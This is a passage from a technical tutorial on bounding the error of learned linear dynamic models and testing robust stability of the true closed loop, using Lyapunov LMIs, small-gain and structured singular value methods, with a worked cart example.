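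One solution is to set w-bar from a physical limit, such as the strongest gust possible at the site, and use an error bound that also covers bounded noise. Bounds for sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's, cover any bounded noise with mean zero. *Non-asymptotic Bounds of Learning-based Linear MPC With Input Constraints* (Lei, Siriya and colleagues, 2026) relies on a least-squares bound of this type that holds along a single trajectory, even while the system is still unstable.

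If large shocks are more common than that, the bound has to change. *Learning Linear Systems under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) derives a least-squares bound that depends on the moments of the noise distribution. It assumes exponential stability, which the cart lacks when its controller is off.

### Other kinds of bound

A confidence ellipsoid is a region of matrices that contains the true ones with probability at least 1 - delta. It is longer in the directions that the data determine poorly. The data-dependent inequality above gives a bound of this kind. *Finite-sample bounds for multi-output system identification* (2026) extends the idea to systems in which one unknown quantity, such as a mass, appears in several equations. Its bound on the one-step prediction error holds with probability 1 - delta simultaneously for all states, all inputs and all times up to T.

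If the noise is bounded by w-bar, the engineer can keep every pair (A, B) that satisfies |x+ - Ax - Bu| ≤ w-bar for every record. This method is called set membership, and the set it produces always contains the true pair. The set can also shrink quickly. If someone measures a single unknown number 99 times with errors spread evenly between -0.01 and 0.01, the interval of values consistent with all the readings has an average width of 0.0004, and the width falls like 1/N instead of 1/√N. If the engineer cautiously sets w-bar to 0.02, however, the interval never becomes narrower than 0.02. If w-bar is too small, the set may exclude the true pair or be empty. According to Lei and colleagues, such methods also typically assume that the engineer already knows a bounded set containing the true parameters.

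*Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (2026) finds the faster rate for bilinear systems, in which the input also multiplies the state. Reducing the error to ε takes roughly 1/ε samples, compared with 1/ε² in Proposition 1.1.

Engineers can use Gaussian processes when they don't know a system's equations. The engineer chooses a kernel, a function that specifies how similar the values at two points should be, and obtains from the data a predicted mean and variance at every state and input. The variance is small near the data and grows away from them. Schoellig and colleagues caution that these models predict only one step ahead. To predict several steps, a controller has to propagate the uncertainty from each step to the next, usually with approximations. Some of these approximations ignore the correlation between successive predictions.

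Conformal prediction can bound the error of any model. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) apply it to a neural network that learns how a small quadrotor departs from its nominal model. They hold back part of the data, record the network's error on each held-out point, and take a high quantile of those errors. The error at a new point is below that quantile with the chosen probability if the new point and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A 95% bound requires at least 19 held-out points.

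Flight data are not exchangeable, because they are correlated in time and the wind changes. Pan and colleagues therefore give recent errors more weight, multiplying the weight by a factor ρ below 1 for each step into the past. They also give some weight to an infinite error, and in their formula this is always more than 1 - ρ of the total weight. With ρ = 0.9, it is more than 10%, so a 95% bound is infinite no matter how much data there is. Weighting also can't account for a change that happens after the last measurement.

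A neural network's worst-case error can also be bounded using Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change with its input. Schoellig and colleagues note that the product of the norms of a network's weight matrices is such a constant for common activation functions. If the engineer also knows a constant for the true system, the error at a new point is at most the error measured at the nearest recorded point, plus w-bar, plus the sum of the two constants times the distance between the points. The product can be very loose, since three layers with norm 2 give a constant of 8.

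| Method | What has to be true | Guarantee | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound or ellipsoid | Linear system (or known basis), light-tailed independent noise | Probabilistic | All |
| Bootstrap | Linear system, known noise distribution | Approximate, probabilistic | All |
| Set membership | Linear system, noise within w-bar | Worst-case | All |
| Gaussian process | Suitable kernel and noise model | Probabilistic | One, unless the band holds at all states together |
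| Conformal prediction | Exchangeable data | Probabilistic | One |
| Lipschitz bound | Known constants, noise within w-bar | Worst-case | All, but loose far from the data |

The column on steps shows how much of a run a 95% guarantee covers. A correct bound on A and B stays correct for as long as the machine doesn't change. A conformal bound can fail at any step, so covering 100 steps with 95% confidence by adding up the failure probabilities requires 99.95% confidence at each step and at least 1,999 calibration points.

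### How the bounds fail

Data gathered under one controller can fail to show how the system will behave under another. If the old controller applied u = Kx throughout, with no added probing, then the matrices A - vK and B + v fit the data exactly as well as A and B for any vector v, because the two changes cancel. Under a different gain K', they no longer cancel, and the closed-loop model is off by v(K' - K). Suppose an engineer fits the cart on data from its present controller and then switches to the aggressive gain [-1, -2]. A v of length 0.1, which the engineer could not detect from any amount of such data, makes the new closed-loop matrix wrong by 0.125, about twice the epsilon of 0.0647 that was meant to cover this gain. Adding small random pushes to the old controller's input removes the ambiguity.

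Correlated noise is worse, because more data does not remove the error it causes. Take a single state with x+ = 0.5x + w, where each disturbance carries over half of the previous one, as a gust of wind might. The state is then correlated with the next disturbance, and least squares attributes part of that disturbance to the dynamics. The estimate converges to 0.8 instead of 0.5. The bootstrap simulates independent noise, so its error estimate would keep shrinking as data accumulates.

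A wrong kernel or basis can make a model's uncertainty estimate too small where it has no data. Schoellig and colleagues fit terrain height, h(p) = 0.01 cos(18p), from noisy measurements with a gap in the middle. With a periodic basis that matches the terrain, the fit is accurate even across the gap. With the wrong basis or badly chosen kernel settings, the predicted mean is biased and the uncertainty band is too narrow. For a fixed kernel, a Gaussian process computes its variance from the locations of the measurements, not their values, so even readings far from the prediction do not widen the band.

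The test error can also be small when the error in the matrices is large. In the two-step rollouts considered earlier, the position moves only because of noise of about 0.003 before the regression. An error of 0.5 in A-hat's coefficient on position would add about 0.0015 to a typical prediction, which is half the size of the noise. The model would pass any test on similar data, even though |A-hat - A| is at least 0.5, or 25 times eps_A.

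Bounding parameter error from average prediction error therefore requires an argument about excitation. *From PAC bounds on the generalization error to PAC bounds* (2026) gives one for linear and bilinear systems with bounded inputs and noise. It first bounds how far the learned model's expected error can exceed the best achievable, then converts this into a bound on the parameter error.

### How much data a system can require

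Researchers use sample complexity to measure how hard a system is to identify. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) calls a class of systems learnable if, for any required accuracy and confidence, some finite number of samples is enough.

Current bounds require some of their data only because the proofs are loose. Zhou and Tu (2026), in *CLT-Optimal Parameter Error Bounds for Linear System Identification*, show that for some systems the best existing least-squares bounds overstate the squared error by a factor of n, the number of state variables. With 100 state variables, the bound on the error itself would be ten times too large. Their sharper bounds cover stable systems and data from many trajectories, and in the norm used here they come within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate. The cart has only two state variables, so this effect accounts for little of the gap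 between 0.02 and a true error near 0.0003. Most of that gap comes from constants like the 16.

But Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, prove that for certain classes of linear systems, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows at least exponentially with the number of state variables, whatever algorithm the engineer uses. In these systems, inputs and noise enter at only a few states and reach the others through weak links.

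Their simulated example is a chain in which each state's next value is half its current value plus half its neighbour's, and input and noise enter only at the end. The number of samples least squares needed appeared to grow exponentially with the chain's length. The Gramian's smallest eigenvalue may explain this growth. With unit excitation over a long run, it is 1.33 for one state, 0.50 for two and 0.16 for three. If the bound's dependence on λ holds here, each added state multiplies the data needed by about three.

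When inputs or noise reach every state directly, a number of samples polynomial in n is enough. When they reach some states only indirectly, Tsiamis and Pappas relate the difficulty to the controllability index, roughly the number of steps inputs and noise take to reach every state. For systems that are controllable by a fixed margin, the sample requirement grows at most exponentially in this index, so a large system with a small index is still easy to learn. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) extends the hardness result from estimating a model to learning a controller.

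An engineer with a long, weakly coupled chain would do better to add actuators along it or use physical knowledge of the links than to collect more data from one end, which soon becomes hopeless.

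## Testing the true loop with one Lyapunov function

The true loop is x+ = (M + E)x + w. The stability test omits w because w cannot make a stable linear loop unstable. With the matrix P, V = x'Px falls at every step of the learned loop, and the test checks whether an error of size epsilon could cancel that fall.

### The basic test

With M + E in place of M, V changes in one step by

x'(M'PM - P)x + 2x'M'PEx + x'E'PEx.

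For Q = I, the term x'(M'PM - P)x is exactly -|x|². The term x'E'PEx is at most λ_max epsilon²|x|², where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of P. The cross term 2x'M'PEx can have either sign. It is twice the inner product of P^(1/2)Mx and P^(1/2)Ex, so it is at most twice the product of their lengths. Since x'M'PMx = x'Px - |x|², the length of P^(1/2)Mx is at most sqrt(λ_max - 1)|x|, and the length of P^(1/2)Ex is at most sqrt(λ_max) epsilon|x|. The total change in V is therefore at most

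(-1 + 2 sqrt(λ_max(λ_max - 1)) epsilon + λ_max epsilon²)|x|².

The bracket is a quadratic in epsilon, and it is negative below its positive root. This gives the test:

epsilon < 1 - sqrt(1 - 1/λ_max).

If the inequality holds, V falls at every nonzero state for every allowed E, so the true loop is stable. The right side is 1 - r, where r is the decay factor of the learned loop. For the cart, λ_max = 6.216 and the limit on epsilon is 0.0840. The actual epsilon is 0.0406, about half the limit, so the test passes.

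The error also slows the guaranteed decay. The P-norm of (M + E)x is at most the P-norm of Mx plus the P-norm of Ex. Write t for the ratio of |x| to the P-norm of x. Relative to the P-norm of x, the sum is then at most

sqrt(1 - t²) + sqrt(λ_max) epsilon t.

Whenever the test passes, the sum is largest at the smallest possible t, 1/sqrt(λ_max), where it equals r + epsilon. The cart's decay factor therefore worsens from 0.916 to 0.957, and the guaranteed time for the P-norm to halve grows from 8 steps to 16. The cart on the bowed track, whose motor delivers 98% of the commanded force, does somewhat better than the guarantee, with a worst-case decay factor of 0.932.

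This cart would have failed the test under a cruder bound. Converting the size of E to the P-norm through the constant sqrt(λ_max/λ_min) = 2.40 gives the condition 2.40 epsilon < 1 - r, which limits epsilon to 0.035. A failed test may therefore mean only that the terms were bounded too loosely.

### Searching for a better P

The basic test is still loose because it assumes that the worst cases of several bounds happen at the same state, and because it uses the P that came from Q = I. A stronger test removes both sources of slack by having a computer search for P.

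Write e for the push Ex. The matrix E can produce exactly those pushes with |e| ≤ epsilon|x|, so the requirement is that V(Mx + e) < V(x) for every nonzero x and every such e. Both conditions are quadratic in the pair (x, e), and one has to imply the other. The S-procedure replaces this implication with a single inequality. It looks for a number τ ≥ 0, called a multiplier, such that

V(x) - V(Mx + e) - τ(epsilon²|x|² - |e|²) > 0

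for every (x, e) except zero. Whenever the push is within its limit, the bracket is nonnegative, so V must fall. Collecting the terms in x and e turns this into the condition that the matrix

[[P - M'PM - τ epsilon² I, -M'P], [-PM, τI - P]]

is positive definite. This is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), meaning that the unknowns P and τ enter it linearly. Its solutions form a convex set, which standard solvers can search efficiently.

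If a suitable τ exists, the implication holds. Yakubovich's S-lemma proves the converse. Van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi (2020) review this result in *From noisy data to feedback controllers*. They point out that the S-procedure also works with several quadratic constraints, using one multiplier for each, but is then conservative in general.

For the cart, keeping the P from Q = I and choosing only τ raises the limit on epsilon from 0.0840 to 0.0953. Letting the solver choose P as well raises it to 0.175, the reciprocal of the loop's H-infinity norm, a limit that *A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability* (2026) derives for continuous time. One solution for epsilon = 0.15 is

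P = [[11, 10], [10, 16]], with τ = 125.

The search can also certify a decay factor of g if we replace the P in the top left block with g²P and leave M'PM unchanged. At the cart's actual epsilon, the matrix P above guarantees a decay factor of 0.90 per step, compared with 0.957 from the basic test. The rest of the example uses the simpler P and its factor of 0.957.

If the search succeeds, the solver returns numerical values for P and τ. Otherwise it reports that the inequality is infeasible, which means that no single quadratic function works for the whole error set, though the true loop may still be stable. As with the Lyapunov equation, the engineer should check separately that the returned P and the block matrix are positive definite.

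### Error sets with corners and ellipsoids

A bound on the size of E allows errors in every direction, although physical knowledge often rules most of them out. In the cart's model, position changes by the velocity, and there may be no reason to doubt this. Suppose the only unknowns are the bow of the track, which pushes with a force between -0.02 and 0.02 per unit of position, and the strength of the motor, which is between 98% and 102% of its nominal value. The possible closed-loop matrices then form a parallelogram with four corners, M_1 to M_4, and the test becomes

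M_i'PM_i - P negative definite for i = 1, ..., 4, with the same P.

Checking the corners is enough, because for a fixed x the P-norm of Mx is a convex function of M, and a convex function on a parallelogram is largest at a corner. With the P from Q = I, the decay factors at the four corners are 0.900, 0.914, 0.920 and 0.932. Every loop in the parallelogram therefore multiplies the P-norm by at most 0.932. The worst corner is the bowed cart with the weak motor.

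This method suits systems with a few uncertain physical quantities, because the number of corners doubles with each one. A system with ten states, one input and independent errors in all 110 entries of A and B would have 2^110 corners.

An ellipsoid needs only one inequality, however many entries are uncertain. For a given K, the least-squares bound computed from the data has the form |Ex|² ≤ x'Sx, so the engineer only has to replace epsilon² I with S in the LMI. Schoellig and colleagues also describe ellipsoids that bound a weighted sum of the squared errors in all the entries. At any state, such an ellipsoid allows the same values of Ex as the matching bound on the size of E, so the test gives the same answer for both.

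*Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (Bartos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an ellipsoid that contains the true matrices at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability. An engineer with such a bound can repeat the test as new data arrive without adding up failure probabilities.

### Testing every model that fits the data

The error set can also come straight from the recorded data, without a learned model in the middle. The simplest case is a record with no noise. Put the recorded states in the columns of a matrix X, the inputs in U and the next states in X+, so that X+ = AX + BU. Schoellig and colleagues show how to write the Lyapunov condition in terms of these matrices. Suppose a matrix Θ satisfies UΘ = KXΘ, and write R = XΘ. Then

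X+Θ = AXΘ + BUΘ = (A + BK)R,

so the engineer can evaluate (A + BK)R without knowing A or B. If R is symmetric and positive definite, the condition for stability is that R - (A + BK)R(A + BK)' is positive definite, which is an LMI in Θ. Here R is the inverse of the P used so far. The method covers every stabilising gain if the rows of X and U are linearly independent.

With noise, many pairs (A, B) fit the record. Van Waarde and colleagues use a form of set membership that bounds the total noise, for example by WW' ≤ Φ, where the columns of W are the disturbances during the experiment. For a pair to be consistent with the record, its residuals X+ - AX - BU must satisfy the same bound. This is a quadratic inequality in the matrices A and B, and so is the Lyapunov condition for a given R. Testing whether every consistent model is stable therefore again means testing whether one quadratic inequality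 implies another, now with matrices as the variables.

Van Waarde and colleagues' matrix S-lemma turns this question into an LMI with one multiplier and a small positive margin. Under a mild condition on the data, the LMI has a solution if and only if some R and K work for all models consistent with the data. Their solver also chooses K, but an engineer can fix it at the existing gain. The matrix in the LMI has 3n + m rows for n states and m inputs, which is 7 for the cart, regardless of the record's length. A follow-up, *Quadratic matrix inequalities with applications to data-based control* (2022), removes K from the search and recovers it afterwards from a formula.

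Their smallest example shows why it can help to keep the consistent set intact. It has one state, and the true values are A = B = 1. The record has three steps: from state 0 with input -0.5 to state 0, from 0 with input 0.5 to 1, and from 1 with input -1.5 to 0. The squared noise adds up to at most 1. Writing out the residuals shows that (A, B) fits this record exactly when

(A - 1.5B)² ≤ B(2 - B)/2.

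With the gain K = -1.5, the closed loop is A - 1.5B. The right side is never more than 0.5, so every consistent closed loop has magnitude at most 0.71 and is stable.

Yet the data only narrow A to between -0.16 and 3.16, and B to between 0 and 2. With separate error bounds around the midpoints of these ranges, epsilon is 1.66 + 1.5 × 1 = 3.16, more than three times the basic test's limit of 1. The set passes because the errors in A and B largely cancel under this gain, which separate bounds don't account for. Van Waarde and colleagues prove that two earlier data-based methods find no controller for this record.

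Another test of the method used a three-state unstable system, with 20 recorded steps and 100 data sets at each noise level. At the lowest level, where the squared length of the noise was at most 0.5, the method found a stabilising controller every time. At the highest, where the limit was 2.4, it found one for 73% of the data sets. More noise enlarges the consistent set, and eventually no single R and K works for every system in it.

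A looser assumed noise bound can worsen a controller's performance even when the noise itself is unchanged. In a six-state model of a fighter aircraft, the loop's average response to noise was measured by the square of its H2 norm, for which the best possible value is 1.000. With a noise bound 35% above the nominal level, the controller achieved 3.579. Tightening the bound to 22% above nominal, with the same noise, reduced this to 2.706.

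For the same reason, more data cannot always make up for a cautious bound. If the engineer knows only that each disturbance is at most w-bar, the bound on WW' over T steps is T w-bar² I, which grows as fast as the data. In the cart's earlier experiment with two inputs acting on the regressed state, the consistent set would still allow errors of about 0.015 in A, however many rollouts the engineer ran.

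### Errors that change over time

A common P does more than prove each possible loop stable. V falls at every step for whichever E applies at that step, so E may change from one step to the next without affecting the proof. Stability of each fixed loop is not enough for this, as two matrices show:

M1 = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and M2 = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

M1 and M2 are each stable on their own, since M1² = M2² = 0 and any state reaches the origin within two steps. But if the loop alternates between them, the state (0, 1) goes to (2, 0) under M1 and then to (0, 4) under M2, growing by a factor of 4 every two steps. No common P can exist, because V would have to decrease at both steps, but its value at (0, 4) is 16 times its value at (0, 1).

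The two matrices even share an envelope, since the size of every power M_i^k is at most 4 × 0.5^k. So an envelope that holds for each fixed model does not rule out instability when the loop switches between models. Bartos and colleagues prove that a single envelope holds for every model in a small enough set and every gain close enough to a stabilising one, but they give no formula for how small the set must be.

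*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020) shows that when an algorithm designs each controller from its current estimate of the system, and the estimates are accurate enough, the loops these controllers form with the true system all share a Lyapunov function. This is a stronger property than each loop being stable on its own, and it is useful when the algorithm updates its gain during operation, because each update changes the loop.

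A test with a common P covers a machine that changes over time only if the error bound epsilon includes any expected wear as well as the estimation error.

However, a common P may not exist even when every fixed model is stable. If the 2 in both matrices is replaced by 1.5 and the true loop is some fixed mixture θM1 + (1 - θ)M2, with θ between 0 and 1, its eigenvalues are ±1.5 sqrt(θ(1 - θ)). These never exceed 0.75 in magnitude, so every mixture is stable. But alternating between M1 and M2 still multiplies the state by 2.25 every two steps, which rules out a common P. If the unknown is a constant, such as the mass of an unchanging load, the test therefore rejects a controller that stabilizes the true loop.

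Parameter-dependent Lyapunov functions avoid this by allowing each model its own P. For the mixtures, take P(θ) = θP_1 + (1 - θ)P_2, and look for P_1, P_2 and a shared matrix G such that

[[P_i, M_i'G'], [GM_i, G + G' - P_i]]

is positive definite for i = 1 and i = 2. For a given G, this matrix is linear in M_i and P_i together, so if it is positive definite at both corners, it is positive definite for every mixture. Multiplying it by [I, -M'] on the left and the transpose on the right leaves P - M'PM. Each mixture therefore has its own valid Lyapunov function.

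The matrices with 1.5 pass this test with G = I, P_1 = diag(0.2, 1.8) and P_2 = diag(1.8, 0.2). The proof doesn't cover alternating between the matrices, because changing from P_1 to P_2 can multiply V by nine. If θ drifts slowly, the engineer can require M(θ)'P(θ+)M(θ) < P(θ) for every permitted change from θ to θ+, meaning that the right side minus the left is positive definite. Van Waarde and colleagues use a common matrix and leave model-dependent ones for future work.

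### Carrying a decrease over to the true system

The basic test subtracts the largest increase in V that the model's error could cause from the decrease in V on the learned model. Several papers from 2026 apply the same idea to nonlinear systems, where the Lyapunov function may also come from data.

*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the difference between the predicted and true changes in a learned Lyapunov function by the function's Lipschitz constant times the error in the predicted next state. If the predicted decrease is at least the required amount minus a small slack, this bound gives a limit on how much model error can be tolerated. But the paper's formula for the limit adds the slack to the required decrease, when it should subtract the slack according to the preceding inequality. The printed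 limit is therefore too high whenever the slack is positive.

*Koopman--Lyapunov and Koopman--Riccati Controller Synthesis* (2026) uses Koopman operators, which describe a nonlinear system by its linear action on functions of the state. An engineer checks the decrease condition on sampled data, and the paper bounds how far the true system can violate it. The bound is proportional to |x|², so a quadratic decrease can outweigh it at every distance from the origin if the constant of proportionality is small enough. The paper leaves out a constant factor, so its result shows how the bound scales but gives no number to compare with epsilon. The bound also shrinks slowly, as the inverse cube root of the gap between an approximation parameter and the loop's growth rate, so halving it requires a gap eight times as large.

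In *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) control the probability distribution of a system's state, which they describe by a finite list of parameters. They compute a Lyapunov function and a policy on an approximate model, then account for two errors. Δ_f is the most the true Lyapunov function can change when the predicted next state replaces the real one. Δ_U is the largest difference between the computed and true Lyapunov functions. Since Δ_U enters at both the start and the end of a step, the true Lyapunov function falls by at least the predicted decrease minus (Δ_f + 2Δ_U).

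Because the predicted decrease shrinks to zero at the target while a uniform error bound stays positive, the Lyapunov function is guaranteed to fall strictly only outside a residual set around the target. Shen and colleagues obtain convergence to the target if the total error is zero, or if it shrinks fast enough near the target to leave a positive decrease. They also assume that the uniform error bounds hold and that both the true and approximate systems stay in the region where the bounds apply. Each assumption needs its own proof.

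For the cart, the form of the error bound affects where V is guaranteed to fall. The push Ex is at most 0.0406|x|, and with this bound V falls everywhere except at the origin. If the engineer had recorded only that the push is at most 0.0406 wherever |x| is at most 1, the cross term could be as large as 0.404|x|, and E'PE could add another 0.010. The same P would then guarantee a fall in V only where |x| exceeds 0.43.

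## Testing the true loop by its gain

Another way to test M + E needs no Lyapunov function and treats the model's error as a separate block in feedback with the learned closed loop. The loop produces the state x, the error turns x into the push e = Ex, and the push re-enters the loop. If the signal is guaranteed to shrink on each trip around, the connection is stable.

### The small-gain theorem

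The size of a signal here is the square root of its energy, which is the sum of its squared lengths over all steps. The gain of a system is the largest factor by which the system, starting from rest, can multiply the size of a signal. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, states that two stable systems in feedback form a stable loop if the product of their gains is below one.

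Suppose the learned loop has gain g and the error block has gain epsilon. The total push on the loop is e + w, so the size of x is at most g times the sizes of e and w together, and the size of e is at most epsilon times the size of x. Combining these gives, when g × epsilon is below one,

size of x ≤ g / (1 - g epsilon) × size of w.

A complete proof first cuts the signals off at a finite time, so that the sizes being subtracted are all finite. The argument never uses linearity. The error block may have memory, change over time or be nonlinear, as long as its gain has a known bound.

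### The gain of the learned loop

The resolvent of M is the matrix

R(z) = (zI - M)^(-1),

where z is a complex number. When z = e^(iθ), a point on the unit circle, R(z) gives the steady response to a push that oscillates by θ radians per step. The largest value of |R(z)| on the circle is the H-infinity norm, and it equals the gain from pushes to states.

For the cart,

R(z) = (z - 0.5)^(-2) [[z, 1], [-0.25, z - 1]].

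|R(z)| is 1.00 for a push that changes sign at every step (z = -1) and 1.52 for a push that repeats every four steps. It peaks at 5.70 for a constant push (z = 1), where R(1) = [[4, 4], [-1, 0]]. The upper right entry is 4, so a constant push of 0.01 on the velocity holds the learned cart at 0.04.

In their Lemma 3.4, Dean and colleagues show that a controller that stabilises the learned model also stabilises the true system if the H-infinity norm of E R(z) is below one. Their lemma also covers controllers with memory. For a constant K, one can prove it directly from

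zI - (M + E) = (I - E R(z))(zI - M).

If M + E had an eigenvalue z on or outside the unit circle, the left side would be singular at z. Since M is stable, zI - M is invertible, so I - E R(z) would be singular, which requires |E R(z)| ≥ 1. But |E R(z)| is never larger outside the circle than its maximum on the circle, so if that maximum is below one, M + E has no such eigenvalue.

Since |E R(z)| is at most epsilon times |R(z)|, the cart passes if epsilon is below 1/5.70 = 0.1754. Its epsilon is 0.0406, so it passes, and the product of the gains is 0.0406 × 5.70 = 0.23.

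### The error that reaches the limit

No test could raise this limit if it knows only the size of E. The matrix R(1) stretches the unit vector v = (0.718, 0.696) the most, into 5.70 times the unit vector y = (0.992, -0.126). Take

E = 0.1754 v y' = [[0.125, -0.016], [0.121, -0.015]].

This matrix has size 0.1754, and (M + E)y = y. The true loop therefore has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, and a cart in state y never returns to the centre.

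E is real because the peak is at z = 1. If the peak were elsewhere on the unit circle, the same construction could give a complex matrix, and the smallest real E that destabilises the loop might be larger. The limit is still exact if the error block can have its own dynamics, because it can then shift the phase of an oscillation. Dean and colleagues note that small-gain methods give an exact solution for errors that are arbitrary linear time-invariant systems of bounded norm.

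In *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited*, Noferini and Poloni (2026) survey distances of this kind, including the distance from a stable matrix to the nearest unstable one. They mention that using such a distance to measure robustness is somewhat controversial, particularly when the perturbations have structure. The E above illustrates this problem, since no bow in the track or weakness in the motor could produce its first row.

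### Separate bounds for A and B

The bound epsilon = eps_A + eps_B |K| also discards information. In the worst state y, the controller commands a force of only 0.12, although |K| is 1.03, so an error in B can have little effect there.

Proposition 3.5 of Dean and colleagues keeps the two errors apart. For any α between 0 and 1, the norm of E R(z) is at most

H_α = H-infinity norm of [eps_A R / sqrt(α); eps_B K R / sqrt(1 - α)],

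where the semicolon stacks one block above the other. To prove it, write E R as the product of [D_A sqrt(α)/eps_A, D_B sqrt(1 - α)/eps_B] and this stacked matrix. The first factor has size at most sqrt(α + 1 - α) = 1. Their Corollary 3.6 concludes that the true loop is stable if H_α is below one. They use the bound to design controllers, but point out that it also applies to a controller designed as if the learned model were exact.

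The cart's H_α is 0.162 at α = 1/2 and 0.129 at the best value, α = 0.88. The table shows the limit on a common error bound, eps_A = eps_B, under each test. The last row uses the structured test described below.

| Test | Limit on eps_A = eps_B |
|---|---|
| Lyapunov test with Q = I, using epsilon | 0.041 |
| Small gain, using epsilon | 0.086 |
| H_α with α = 1/2 | 0.123 |
| H_α with α = 0.88 | 0.155 |
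| Only the bow and the motor strength uncertain | 0.200 |

There are again real errors D_A and D_B, each of size 0.155, that put an eigenvalue at 1, so the test with the best α is exact for this cart.

### Why the two routes agree

The Lyapunov test with Q = I allowed an epsilon of 0.0840, less than half the small-gain limit. The bounded-real lemma explains the difference. For the loop x+ = Mx + w, it states that M is stable and the H-infinity norm of R is below γ if and only if some positive definite P makes

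[[P - M'PM - I, -M'P], [-PM, γ²I - P]]

positive definite. This is the LMI that the S-procedure produced, divided by τ epsilon², with γ = 1/epsilon and P rescaled. That is why the earlier search over P stopped at the same limit, 1/5.70.

One half of the lemma takes only a few lines. The LMI says that, for every x and w that are not both zero,

V(Mx + w) - V(x) < γ²|w|² - |x|².

Adding this up over a motion that starts at the origin leaves V of the final state on the left. V cannot be negative, so the energy of x is at most γ² times the energy of w. The converse, that a gain below γ guarantees a suitable P, is a form of the Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov lemma. The original result, published by Vladimir Yakubovich in 1962, replaces an inequality at every frequency with a single matrix inequality.

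*LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) lists five equivalent forms of the discrete-time lemma. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H-infinity Robustness Guarantee* (2019) gives a continuous-time version. When the output is the state itself, this version requires M'P + PM + I + P²/γ² to be negative definite.

A better P has to take future pushes into account. Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, use a game in which an opponent chooses the pushes. Applied to the learned loop, the opponent gains |x|² and pays γ²|w|² at each step, and the value of the game from state x is x'Px, with

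P = I + M'UM, where U = P + P(γ²I - P)^(-1)P.

If γ is very large, the penalty on pushing outweighs any benefit. U then approaches P, and the equation becomes the Lyapunov equation with Q = I, whose solution P measures the future energy of a cart that nobody pushes again. For the cart with γ = 1/0.15, the game gives a P of about [[3.7, 3.3], [3.3, 5.4]], compared with [[3.1, 2.5], [2.5, 4.1]] from the Lyapunov equation. Three times the game's matrix is roughly [[11, 10], [10, 16]], which solved the earlier LMI for epsilon = 0.15.

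Because a common P also covers errors that change over time, such variation does not lower the limit when the error has no structure.

The LMI also avoids the common mistake of evaluating |R(z)| on a grid of frequencies and missing the peak. If M is 0.999 times a rotation, the true norm is 1,000, but a grid of 1,000 points on the upper half of the circle can straddle the peak and give 537. An engineer who relied on that figure would accept errors almost twice as large as the loop can tolerate.

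### Errors with known structure

Suppose the only unknowns are again the bow of the track, which adds a force b per unit of position, and the motor's relative error β, so that it delivers 1 + β times the commanded force. Then E = [[0, 0], [b - 0.25β, -β]], and z is an eigenvalue of the true loop when

(z - 0.5)² = b + β(0.75 - z).

On the unit circle this requires |b| + |β| |0.75 - z| ≥ |z - 0.5|². When b and β have equal limits, the inequality is easiest to satisfy at z = 1, where it becomes |b| + 0.25|β| ≥ 0.25. The loop therefore tolerates any combination of errors with |b| and |β| both below 0.2. At b = 0.2 and β = -0.2, the true closed-loop matrix is [[1, 1], [0, 0.2]], so a cart at rest stays where it is.

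The structured singular value, written μ, generalises this calculation. The separate errors form the diagonal blocks of a matrix Δ, and N(z) is the response of the learned loop from the outputs of these errors back to their inputs. *Five-Full-Block Structured Singular Values of Real Matrices Equal Their Upper Bounds* (Troeng, 2020) defines μ(N) as the reciprocal of the size of the smallest Δ with the given structure for which I - NΔ is singular. If no such Δ exists, μ(N) is zero. The loop is stable for every permitted Δ smaller than the reciprocal of the largest μ on the circle. For the bow and the motor, the largest μ is 5.

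Ignoring the structure replaces μ with the ordinary size of N, which is 5.83 for this pair at z = 1. Rescaling recovers the difference by multiplying the signals entering each block by a positive number d_j and dividing the signals leaving it by d_j. This leaves each error unchanged but changes the size of N, and the smallest size over all scalings is an upper bound on μ. An engineer can compute this bound by convex optimisation, and for the cart it is exactly 5. The α of Dean and colleagues rescales the two blocks D_A and D_B in the same way, which is why the best α gave an exact limit.

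The upper bound equals μ only for some structures. A full block is one whose entries are all free. According to Troeng, the bound is exact for up to three full complex blocks but can exceed μ with four. His own result extends exactness to five blocks when N is real, and he gives a counterexample with six. But N(z) is generally complex except at z = 1 and z = -1, so the five-block result helps only when the peak is at one of those points. *Optimizing the Kreiss constant* relies on the bound also being exact for one repeated real parameter and one full complex block.

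Computing μ is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every large problem. Noferini and Poloni report that a related problem, which puts no limit on the size of the errors, is also NP-hard. The problem is to decide whether a set of real matrices that depends linearly on some free parameters contains a singular one.

*Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* (2014) shows that the upper bound on μ equals a modified μ, which lets the uncertain quantities be operators that need not commute. So when the bound exceeds μ, it may still be the correct value for a wider class of errors.

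Physical constants are real numbers, so bounds that allow complex errors can be stricter than necessary. If only the motor is uncertain, the complex limit on |β| is 0.745, but a constant real β causes no instability until it reaches -1, when the motor produces no force. The destabilising error at 0.745 is a lag in which the motor delivers 60% of the commanded force about 1.4 steps late, on an oscillation with a period of 10.7 steps that never dies out. An engineer who can rule out such lags may use the larger limit for real β. Troeng shows that for a real N with at most two full blocks, the smallest destabilising perturbation can always be real, and that this fails with three.

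### Integral quadratic constraints and neural networks

Some blocks have properties that a gain does not capture. The neural activation function tanh, for instance, always returns a value between zero and its input. Writing v for the input and e for the output, this means

e(v - e) ≥ 0.

An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) is a more general condition of this kind. A chosen linear filter takes v and e as its inputs, and the sum over time of a quadratic function of the filter's output must not be negative. The gain bound epsilon²|v|² - |e|² ≥ 0 is an IQC without a filter. A filter has memory, so the constraint can relate values from different steps.

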